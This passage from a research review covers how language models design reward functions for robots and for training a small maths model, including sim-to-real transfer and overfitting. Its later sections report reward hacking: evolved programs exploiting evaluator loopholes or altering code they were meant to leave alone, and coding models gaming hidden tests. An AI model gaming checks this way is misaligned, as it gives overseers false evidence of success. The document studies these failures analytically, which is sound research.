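REvolve's reward carried over fairly well to the new landscape. Its policy got through about three quarters of the episode, compared with about half for the other two. REvolve kept its lead in heavy traffic, but its car lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps, which is too few to be much use.

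The reward may not have caused this. Hazra and colleagues suspect the part of the policy that processes camera images, which sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. That would explain why all three rewards did so badly in a scene that people could drive through without trouble, since a policy can't learn to avoid a car it doesn't see in time, whatever the reward. Running the full search again in the busy scene would help settle the question, because a much better result would suggest that the reward was the problem.

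The fitness column shows that reusing the written fitness function is also risky. People drove more than seven times as long as REvolve's policy in heavy traffic, yet their fitness was only 0.07 higher. The function worked well enough in the original scene but barely reflects the most important difference in this one. So anyone who moves a search to a new environment has to check that the fitness function still makes sense there.

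### New searches on unusual tasks

A new search, by contrast, tests whether the method works on a task for which the language model is unlikely to have seen a reward. To check this, Gao and colleagues invented two tasks for the simulated ant. In one, the ant has to lie on its back with its feet pointing up. In the other, it has to run to a checkpoint and back. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewards, and each method had the same budget as on the ordinary IsaacGym tasks. The table gives success rates.

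| Task | Sparse reward | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on its back | 12% | 64% | 59% | 73% |
| Run out and return | 5% | 52% | 63% | 82% |

All three methods did far better than the sparse reward, so they don't depend on recalling a benchmark's published reward. The return trip is better evidence than the lying-down task. Text2Reward included a lying-down ant task in 2023, so GPT-4o-mini could have seen something similar. RF-Agent leads Eureka by only about one standard deviation on the lying-down task, but leads REvolve by more than three on the return trip. The return trip also has two stages with opposite directions of travel, so a reward based only on forward speed would fail at the checkpoint.

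Both tasks still use a familiar robot in a familiar simulator. A field the language model knows little about would be harder. Rewards written by a language model depend on what it learned in training, which limits them on specialised tasks, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents for physical tasks that cites a 2025 survey by Cao and colleagues on this point.

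### The same reward with a different learning algorithm

During a search, each reward is scored by training a policy with a single algorithm and configuration. RF-Agent used PPO for all its tasks, while REvolve used one algorithm for driving and another for the humanoid and hand tasks. The winning reward might therefore suit the algorithm more than the task, a problem Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

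They tested for this on their version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid, where an episode lasts 200 steps. They listed 5,196 rewards by giving each combination of hunger and thirst one of nine values, and left out rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents under each reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. Then they changed one setting and repeated the experiment.

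The two rankings had little in common, so how good a reward was depended largely on the training settings. Changing the discount factor gave rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the agent's estimates, gave 0.11. The correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, which means that the better of two rewards under one setting is also better under the other only about 54% of the time.

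One of the reward functions gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Across 1,000 further training runs with each discount factor, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues used 107 rewards that the people in their study had written, all of which encoded the task correctly in at least the easier layouts. They compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: PPO, A2C and DDQN. The rewards' results under PPO and A2C, which work in similar ways, had a correlation of 0.25. The correlation was 0.13 for PPO and Q-learning, and slightly below zero for the other four pairs. One reward gave about 232,000 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked that reward for its extreme difference, so they trained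 agents with it another 30 times per algorithm. The averages were then about 139,000 and 15,000, so part of the original gap was due to luck, but just over half of it remained.

People overfit their rewards too. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the three neural-network algorithms.

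The correlations probably overstate the problem for someone who only wants a good reward. Many of the 5,196 rewards are too poor for any designer to keep, and how bad rewards rank against each other doesn't matter. Averages over ten agents are also noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. Because the score counts every step of training, a reward that leads to the right policy, but slowly, gets a low score.

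The results for the best rewards avoid the first of these objections and support the same conclusion. The best reward was different for every pair of Q-learning settings and for five of the six pairs of algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which shared the same best reward, the task measure with no shaping. When the researchers compared the best reward for one setting with the top three from another, it did significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

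These results all come from one small grid with rewards made of four numbers. Rewards that language models write for robots might be less sensitive to the learner, but there is reason to expect them to be more sensitive. Booth and colleagues point out that their rewards have no terms for location, which limits how closely they can be tailored to a learner. A program with five components and a temperature in each leaves much more room for tailoring, and a search over 80 or 512 such programs will find tailored rewards if tailoring helps. The published results for REvolve and RF-Agent can't settle this, because they use only one learning algorithm per task.

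Anyone who wants to reuse a reward with a different algorithm can train with the best five or ten candidates from the search rather than only the winner, since their ranking may well change. This precaution takes fairly little compute, and REvolve and RF-Agent already store those candidates.

### From simulation to a physical robot

A policy that works in a simulator can fail on a real robot, because no simulator models friction, motor strength and everything else exactly. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the engineer varies the physics during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions, ideally including the real ones. Someone has to choose which quantities to vary and by how much. The policy won't transfer to the robot if the ranges are too narrow, and it may not learn at all if they are too wide.

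Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had GPT-4 design both the reward and the randomisation. Several of them had also worked on Eureka. Their main test used the Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to walk forward at 2 metres per second. The method has three stages:

1. An ordinary Eureka search finds a reward, but the task description now includes a safety instruction. For the Go1, it asks for steady movement with the torso level and about 0.34 metres up, and for smooth leg movements that stay within the joints' limits.
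2. The system finds out how much the physics can change before the resulting policy fails. It changes one quantity at a time, runs the policy in the altered simulator, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives these limits, decides which quantities to randomise and picks a range for each. It does this 16 times, and the system trains new policies with each of the 16 sets of ranges.

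### What the safety instruction changed

Without the safety instruction, Eureka produced a reward that sums three terms: a reward for speed, a penalty for abrupt changes of action and a penalty for rotation. With the resulting policy, the simulated robot reached 1.83 metres per second by dragging three feet and a hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

With the instruction, the search produced a reward that multiplies five terms:

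reward = exp(−speed error) × exp(−5 × height error) × exp(−5 × tilt) × (1 if every joint is within its limits, otherwise 0) × exp(−0.1 × change in action)

Because this reward multiplies its terms, the robot can't make up for a bad posture by running at the right speed. A torso 10 centimetres too low cuts the reward by 39%, and a single joint beyond its limit cuts it to zero. The other reward has no term for height or joint limits, so it doesn't directly penalise dragging a hip along the floor. The new policy was slightly slower in simulation, at 1.70 metres per second, but it walked on the real robot at 1.21 metres per second even without randomisation.

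The search didn't favor this reward, because it still ranked candidates by how closely the robot kept to the target speed, and a safe gait tends to do slightly worse on that measure. Getting a safe gait therefore depended on GPT-4 following the instruction in the rewards it wrote, and a candidate that ignored it could have won a round. Adding posture to the fitness function would be safer. The comparison also covers only one final reward of each kind, so another search without the instruction might have found an acceptable gait by chance. But the formulas show why one gait was acceptable and the other wasn't.

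Ma and colleagues put safety instructions in the prompt because a penalty added afterwards may be out of proportion to the rest of the reward. If the penalty is too large, the robot learns to do very little.

### Finding the physics that a policy tolerates

The table shows how the second and third stages narrowed five of the ranges for the Go1. The last column gives one of GPT-4's 16 proposals.

| Quantity | Values tried | Values the policy tolerated | GPT-4's choice |
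|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Motor strength (1 is normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Speed of random pushes | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The second stage needs no further training, so it takes little compute. Because it changes only one condition at a time, though, it can miss failures caused by combinations. A policy that works with weak motors and with a heavy load may fail with both together. This is one reason to train on narrower ranges than the policy tolerated.

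GPT-4 gave sensible reasons for its choices. For example, it kept the changes in gravity small because they were only meant to imitate gentle slopes. To measure how much each stage contributed, the researchers tested different versions on a 5-metre track. All rows except the first two use the reward with the safety instruction.

| Training set-up | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
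| Eureka's reward, no randomisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Everything the policy tolerated | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random ranges within the tolerated limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's ranges, without seeing the limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The safety instruction made the biggest difference. With it, the robot walked at 1.21 metres per second instead of falling over. GPT-4's randomisation then added about 0.45 metres per second on average. GPT-4 needed the limits for this, because without them 15 of its 16 sets of ranges led to jerky, dangerous movement, which often made the robot cut power to its motors. The researchers counted these trials as zero, so the average of 0.09 implies that the one remaining policy walked at about 1.4 metres per second.

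Ma and colleagues also tried two standard optimisers that adjust the ranges after each test on the real robot. Even when the optimisers started from the tolerated limits, their policies walked at 1.46 and 1.28 metres per second. The optimisers took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 hours for GPT-4's ranges, because each batch of tests depended on the results of the one before. They also required running half-finished designs on the robot, which can be unsafe.

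### How good are the robot results?

DrEureka's average is the fairest figure to compare with the human design, since picking the best of its 16 policies required testing all of them on the real robot. On average, its policies were about 26% faster. Ma and colleagues list having no way to choose a policy beforehand as a limitation. Each policy trains under its own range of physics, so the policies' scores in simulation aren't comparable.

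The human design's policy also had to learn to walk at many speeds, but the researchers tested it only at 2 metres per second, the one speed DrEureka's policies had practised. The result shows that the automatic design is competitive, which is all Ma and colleagues set out to show. DrEureka's best policy also matched or beat the human design's policy on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet.

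Another test in simulation is consistent with the findings about overfitting. The human-written walking reward came with a curriculum that gradually raised the target speed. When Ma and colleagues fixed the target at 2 metres per second, the policy trained with that reward made little progress, while DrEureka's reward worked without a curriculum. The human-written reward had evidently come to depend on the curriculum.

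The second robot was a four-fingered hand that had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds, sensing only its joint angles and not the cube's position. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.4 radians, or about one and a half turns, compared with 3.2 for the human design. The DrEureka policies averaged only 4.7 radians and dropped the cube after about 16 seconds on average, whereas the human design never dropped it. DrEureka is clearly better on this task for someone who can test 16 policies and keep the best, but the human design might be the safer choice for someone who can test only one.

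The last task had no human design to compare with. The Go1 had to balance and walk on a large yoga ball, which the simulator could model only as a rigid sphere. In the laboratory, it stayed on for 15 seconds on average, with a person holding a level leash to keep it within a small area. Outdoors, the researchers limited its speed, and the robot kept going for more than four minutes over grass, pavements and wooden bridges. It also coped when they kicked the ball or let some of the air out.

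People contributed quite a lot through the prompts, although Ma and colleagues describe the method as working without human supervision. The prompts included the right torso height, the measured weight of the cube, a suitable scale for motor forces and a warning that the real ball was soft. Writing such a prompt is much easier than tuning a dozen reward terms by hand, but it still requires someone who knows the robot.

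DrEureka remains a standard example of transfer to a real robot, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (November 2026) still cites its walking figures to illustrate the point. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) was more cautious with physical hardware and trained no policy for it. The researchers recorded people remotely controlling a real mobile robot as it picked up a cube, lifted a pot and handled scissors. They then ran generated rewards on the recordings, much as CARD does before training. When a successful attempt was paired with a failed one, the successful attempt received the higher average reward in about 96.5% of pairs.

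This shows that the rewards still make sense with data from a real machine, where sensor readings are noisier than in a simulator. As with CARD's check, though, a reward can pass this test even if a policy couldn't learn from it.

### Rewards for training a language model

The same loop can design rewards for training language models. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used it to improve a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at school mathematics. The policy is the small model, its action is a written answer, and fitness is the number of questions it answers correctly. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.

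A larger model, Kimi K2, wrote ten rewards in each of five rounds. Each was a Python function that scored a written answer, and the system added it to three fixed rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. The small model then trained for 500 steps. In each step it wrote four answers to a question, and training made the answers with above-average reward more likely. The prompt for the next round included a ranking of all the rewards so far, with their names and scores, and told Kimi K2 to cover something new. This is more like generating new ideas with a list of what has been tried than like Eureka's revision of the best reward.

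Training one candidate took 40 to 50 minutes, and the whole search took about 40 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The table shows the share of test questions that the trained model answered correctly in the required format.

| Rewards used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three fixed rewards only | 43.8% |
| Fixed rewards plus the best single discovery | 64.9% |
| Fixed rewards plus one discovery from each round | 66.0% |
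| Fixed rewards plus five discoveries picked at random | 2.4% |

Ahmadi and colleagues mainly report a different score, F1, which they say balances correctness against format. Under their definitions, though, F1 equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is the share of correct answers. F1 therefore always gives the same ranking as a, so using the simpler figure loses no information.

The researchers ranked the 50 candidates on the test questions and then reported the final results on the same questions, so some of the apparent gain of about 22 percentage points is luck. With 1,319 questions, chance alone moves a score of 65% by about 1.3 points either way, and retraining the best combination with other random seeds moved it by about 1.7. With that much noise, picking the best of 50 equally good rewards would add roughly 5 points. This can't account for the whole gain, but the researchers could have avoided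 the problem by setting aside some of the training questions for the ranking.

Formatting may explain more of the difference, because a correct answer counted only if the model put it between the right tags. When Ahmadi and colleagues accepted correct numbers anywhere in the text, the score for a combination of the top three discoveries rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the larger combinations. They don't give the lenient score for the model trained on the fixed rewards alone, so some of its deficit could also come from correct answers in the wrong place. Their comparison with other small models leaves out Llama before any training, which would be the most useful baseline.

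The random combination included the worst reward in the pool, which had brought the model down to 3.0% when added by itself. Its collapse therefore shows that one bad reward can ruin a sum of eight. Ahmadi and colleagues take it as proof that the ranked feedback caused the gain, but to test that, they would have to compare the search with 50 rewards that Kimi K2 wrote without seeing any rankings.

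The scores by round suggest that feedback helped a little at most. The average discovery did slightly worse than the fixed rewards alone in the first round and slightly better by the fifth. Two of the five best rewards came from the second round, two from the fifth and one from the fourth. This resembles the finding with Meta-World robots that a large batch of first drafts can do as well as several rounds of revision.

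### Familiar mistakes in a new field

The failures in this search look much like those in robotics. The worst reward gave a bonus of 5 for a correct answer with no more than 30 words of reasoning, and less for a longer one. The model learned to skip the reasoning and guess, and it got 1,270 of the 1,319 questions wrong. Another reward subtracted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to stop the model from giving the answer away early. The model learned to avoid writing the right number in its reasoning, so it had to guess at the end and scored 5.5%.

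The best single reward is very simple. It gives 3 points if the reasoning has at least three lines, fewer points for one or two lines, and subtracts a point if there is no reasoning section. It doesn't score the answer, because the fixed rewards already do that. Like the closeness term for the robot arm, it is a shaping reward that encourages a habit that tends to lead to success.

The rewards would not transfer easily to another benchmark, because their code checks for GSM8K's tags and a numerical answer and would have to be rewritten. The researchers also tested only one benchmark and one small model. A stronger model that already shows its working would gain little from a reward for writing three lines of it.

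## Does a high score mean good behaviour?

A high score is good evidence of good behaviour only if the score covers everything that matters. Reward search moves the problem of specifying what the designer wants from the reward to the fitness measure. If a candidate reward teaches the robot arm to hover over the button, the success rate is zero and the search drops that candidate. But if a policy scores well on the fitness measure without doing what the designer wanted, the search keeps the reward that produced the policy and builds on that reward in the next round.

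A winning score can also be too high through luck. Training new policies with the same reward reveals this, but it won't reveal a flaw in how behaviour is scored, because the new policies can exploit the same flaw.

### Lucky winners

Suppose a search tests 80 candidates, each with a true fitness of 0.60. Training is partly random, so their scores vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 80 scores is, on average, 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 0.72, which is 0.12 above its true fitness. If the designer retrains it with fresh random seeds, its average score falls to about 0.60.

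Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the error smaller. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true fitness and e is that of the noise, the winner's score is too high on average by

κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ depends on the number of candidates and is 2.43 for 80. If the candidates are equally good, s is zero and the formula gives 0.12 again. If s is 0.10, the error falls to about 0.05, and the winner really is about 0.22 better than the average candidate.

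Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score of a greedy search was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on questions it had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Estimates from fresh questions were correct on average, but a single estimate from 64 questions was still off by about 6 points.

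Reward search uses only one or a few training runs per candidate, so a drop like the one Jaswal and colleagues saw after retraining is not surprising.

Fresh runs correct the winner's score, but they don't help if a better reward was passed over because of an unlucky run. A designer can reduce this risk by retraining the best five candidates and choosing among them. Luck can still affect that choice slightly, but with five runs each and the same noise as before, the error would be at most about 0.03.

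Luck can also affect a search that keeps its best reward until a new one beats it, as ERA-S does. When a reward gets a high score by luck, a better reward may fail to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, but they could not establish that it makes a search miss real improvements.

### When a measure can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise definition of a measure that an agent could game. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

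J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected returns under the two functions. One function is what the designer wants, and the other is the measure, or proxy, that training or selection uses.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the kitchen it ignores is never worth more than a room it counts.

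The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while a second cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner gets an average of 0.6 clean rooms from the first policy and 1.5 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If policies may choose actions partly at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. PPO trains policies of this kind, so a fitness measure that adds up rewards over an episode and leaves out something important will almost always be hackable in this sense.

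The definition is strict, because it asks only whether a misleading pair of policies exists, not whether training would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive and proposes a definition that depends on a reference policy, such as a controller that someone already uses. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Reward hacking then means that the policy that is best under the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy:

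J(π_proxy) < J(π_ref).

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this version and proves that, under its assumptions, the rewards its method repairs meet the standard. The newer definition is more useful to a designer deciding whether to deploy a policy. For example, if an old controller presses the button half the time, an arm that only hovers is clearly worse, however well it scores.

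### Better optimisation of a faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when agents get better at maximising a faulty reward. They wrote nine such rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks got larger, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

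In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway. The true goal is to keep journey times short, but the faulty reward increases with average speed. Agents with small neural networks merge and slow the other cars slightly. Agents with larger neural networks stop their cars before they merge, so the cars already on the highway, which outnumber them, never have to slow down. Average speed goes up, but so does average journey time, because the stopped cars are stuck.

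Whether the true reward fell seems to depend on the kind of fault. Four of the rewards measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and the true reward fell in only one of these cases. The other five measured the wrong thing or left something out, and the true reward fell in four of them. The sample is small, but the result is a warning for reward search, where the fitness measure is often a single quantity such as speed.

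Most of the faulty rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but this didn't prevent the problem. But larger networks weren't always harmful. In the Atari game, one faulty reward gave a plane points for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the true score rose too.

Pan and colleagues changed the agent and kept the reward fixed. A reward search puts more pressure on the fitness measure, because it tries dozens or hundreds of rewards and keeps those that raise the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general mechanism in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A simple score gives the same value to many behaviours, and strong optimisation finds the ones easiest to produce, whether or not they are good.

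### How a loophole spreads through a search

This has also happened in searches for other kinds of program. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide what a language model keeps in limited memory. The evaluator didn't check that a program returned the right number of items, and the search found one that exploited this. The researchers added the check, corrected the evolved programs and tested them again. Another run produced a program that had changed code it was supposed to leave alone, and the researchers discarded the program.

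Users of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for programs, report similar problems in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). One program defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The system has an agent that criticises the evaluation before a search starts, which caught many common loopholes, but new ones still appeared during searches.

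*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one candidate with an inflated score can dominate parent selection. In its system, a second agent reads each candidate's code and bars any suspected hack from becoming a parent.

Eureka and RF-Agent have no such check, and their search methods would help a loophole spread. If a reward that exploited a loophole scored highest, Eureka would make it the parent of all 16 candidates in the next round. RF-Agent scales every value by the highest one in the tree, so an inflated score would push the scaled values of rewards that didn't exploit the loophole towards zero. It would also raise the values of the exploiting reward's ancestors. REvolve's sub-populations could contain the damage until the reward migrated, and its human evaluators might notice the behaviour if it was visible on video.

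### Humanoids that hop backwards

Robot benchmarks have loopholes too. In the human study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two authors who rated the clips for completion also rated most of them for naturalness. A clip counted as natural if the robot did the task the way the rater expected. The raters didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was for.

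Nine of the 67 policies trained for humanoid walking and crawling scored above 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. In the paper's examples, the robots flail their limbs.

To check whether this was a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the learned policies. The walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, standing height, a speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. None of these terms depends on which way the robot faces or whether it moves one leg at a time. Rocking probably scores well because the reward depends on speed at each moment, so a robot can collect some reward for each forward movement without getting anywhere.

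The scripted policies are stronger evidence than the nine learned ones because they show directly that behaviour nobody would call walking or crawling can score well. The nine learned policies show that a high score doesn't indicate natural movement, but they don't show that pursuing the score made the movement worse. On these two tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so policies with low scores moved badly too.

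An unnatural policy can also be dangerous. In a task from Assistax, a robot arm has to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which the researchers note is enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward already included terms for contact force, so including the right term in a reward isn't enough if other terms can outweigh it. Assistax also provides a separate reward meant to represent human preferences. The policy did poorly on it, so a designer could have used it as a second check.

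### How far do the raters agree?

The raters' scores correlated less well for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83). The researchers conclude that people find it harder to agree on naturalness, but the evidence is weak. The two raters had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. With so few clips, the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.64 to 0.92 for completion and 0.08 to 0.81 for naturalness.

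On the same clips, however, the raters gave exactly the same score more often for naturalness (53% of the time) than for completion (42%). A correlation can be low even when raters mostly agree, if they give most clips similar scores. But when the researchers showed raters a clip a second time without telling them, the raters repeated their completion score 84% of the time and their naturalness score only 62%. Naturalness is probably somewhat harder to judge, though not in extreme cases such as backwards hopping.

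Most successful behaviour in the study was less strange than this. Raters gave 75 clips high marks for completion, and only 11 of these (15%) got very low marks for naturalness. The researchers chose the clips to cover a range of scores, so the 15% isn't an estimate of how often a search produces such behaviour.

### Feedback about the behaviour

If a fitness measure leaves out how a robot moves, a person can supply that information in words. Ma and colleagues tested this with Eureka on the humanoid that has to run. GPT-4 wrote only one reward per round, and a person's comments replaced the automatic reward reflection. The later rounds went like this:

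| Comment from the person | GPT-4's main changes |
|---|---|
| The robot runs with its torso very low, like a duck | Doubled the reward for an upright torso, rewarded height and penalised a low torso |
| The robot hops on one foot | Added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation, but removed the terms for height and a low torso |
| The penalty for a low torso has disappeared | Restored that penalty |

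Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one showing the result of this process and the other showing the policy from Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the runner shaped by comments, though it was slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

This is an impressive result from a few sentences of feedback. The process tried only one reward in each of five rounds, far fewer than an ordinary Eureka search. However, all 20 people compared the same two policies, so their votes show which of these two runners people prefer, but not how often comments would produce a better one.

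*ICPL* (2024) supports this result with a second experiment, in which people picked the behaviours they preferred and a language model used their choices to rewrite the reward. The task was to make a humanoid jump like a person, which is hard to define a measure for. In one search, the volunteer did not choose a policy that got off the ground by lifting its legs, and later rounds produced a robot that bent its legs and lowered its body before jumping. Of 20 participants, 17 preferred the final policy to one from a search without feedback. If participants had no preference, 17 or more would favour the final policy about once in 800 tries.

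Feedback helps most when it covers something the measure misses. In REvolve's driving experiments, where the written measure worked fairly well, people barely preferred the version with human feedback. Comments based on video can't cover what the video doesn't show, such as the force on the patient's arm. *PhySA* (2026) also suggests that model judges misclassify energetic limb movement as confident walking.

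### What can a reviewer learn from the code?

Ma and colleagues argue that Eureka's rewards are easy to inspect because they are short programs with named components. The humanoid experiment supports this, since the person giving feedback noticed from the code that GPT-4 had removed the penalty for a low torso and asked for it to be restored.

A careful reader can find several kinds of fault in reward code:

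- a term with the wrong sign, as in REvolve's reward for the robot hand;
- a penalty that shrinks when it should grow, as in Eureka's spin penalty;
- a component that disappears between versions;
- a large term that makes the others irrelevant.

Other faults are easy to miss. The same humanoid reward contains a line with the comment "Penalize for jumping (both feet off the ground)". The line counts zeros in two columns of the robot's observations, but the simulator's code shows that these columns hold the forces at two joints, not readings from the feet. Joint forces are rarely exactly zero, so the line probably does almost nothing. It also adds up its count over all the simulated robots training together, so any penalty would apply to every robot at once. The line stayed in the code through the later revisions, and the person who spotted the missing torso penalty didn't mention it. To find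 the fault, a reviewer has to compare the reward with another part of the program and count columns.

Reading a reward function's code doesn't show what an agent will learn from it, even when the code computes what it appears to, as the reward for the hovering arm does. For a robot with 20 joints, nobody can work out from the code all the ways to earn a high return.

Reading the reward code also doesn't reveal faults in the fitness measure. The backwards-hopping humanoid exploits the benchmark's reference reward, which a designer could overlook by checking only the code the language model wrote. The fitness function therefore deserves at least as much attention as the reward code. It stays the same throughout a search, so a reviewer needs to check it only once. Testing it on a few deliberately bad scripted policies would be even better, since the researchers confirmed the loophole in the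 humanoid tasks this way.

The best direct evidence that readable text can act as a safeguard comes from work on prompts. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used a search to improve a language model's instructions under rewards with known loopholes. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following it. When the search produced instructions that exploited a loophole, they usually described the trick openly. Models trained on the same rewards by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. Another language model then deleted the offending instructions, which reduced the hacking and raised the true reward.

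This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. In most of the experiments, Biddulph and Carroll told the optimiser to look for such tricks, and they told the model that cleaned up the instructions which trick to remove. Prompts also differ from reward functions. An instruction to follow the hint describes the behaviour itself, whereas a reward function specifies only what earns reward, and the agent finds the behaviour during training. For example, a humanoid robot can learn to hop even if its reward function never mentions hopping.

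### Will stronger designers widen the gap?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises that as reward search improves, language models will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Its experiments don't test this, because one model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards. Even the paper's best methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, failed to produce consistently successful and natural behaviour on the humanoid and Assistax tasks, so better search didn't close the gap, though the results don't show that it widened it.

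Other research on reward hacking gives conflicting answers about stronger models:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) | Models of different sizes trained on an exploitable reward | Hack rate of 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45% to 50% for base models with 7 to 8 billion |
| *SpecBench* (2026) | Coding agents of different ability | Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden tests, but never zero |
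| *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Model sizes and reward designs | Larger models and better rewards each reduced hacking; the lowest rate was still 11.9% |
| *EvilGenie* (2025) | Coding models from several companies | Hacking fell with ability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on ambiguous problems |

One explanation fits most of these results. Hacking takes some ability, because a very weak model can't find the loophole. A stronger model can also do the intended task more often, so it gains less from the loophole. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents still gained from a loophole because stopping the cars was the better strategy under their reward.

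The kind of training may matter as much as ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. It also warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the tests differ in what they count as hacking and how much opportunity they give for it.

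None of these studies tests the hypothesis itself, because in all of them the model does the task, whereas in reward search the language model writes the reward and a different agent learns from it. Since "walk" implies one foot after the other, a stronger language model may write a reward for that without being asked. But if the search selects only on speed, a reward that produces a faster, uglier gait will still beat it. The DrEureka search also had this weakness.

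On this evidence, the hypothesis is plausible for tasks where an odd movement scores higher than a natural one, and doubtful where natural movement is also the easiest way to score. An experiment using the benchmark's shared program could test it with fairly few resources. Researchers would run the same search with a weak, a medium and a strong language model, and have people rate how natural the resulting policies look without knowing which model was used. They would then compare the ratings of policies with similar scores. Running each search again with naturalness as part of the fitness measure would test the other half of the claim.
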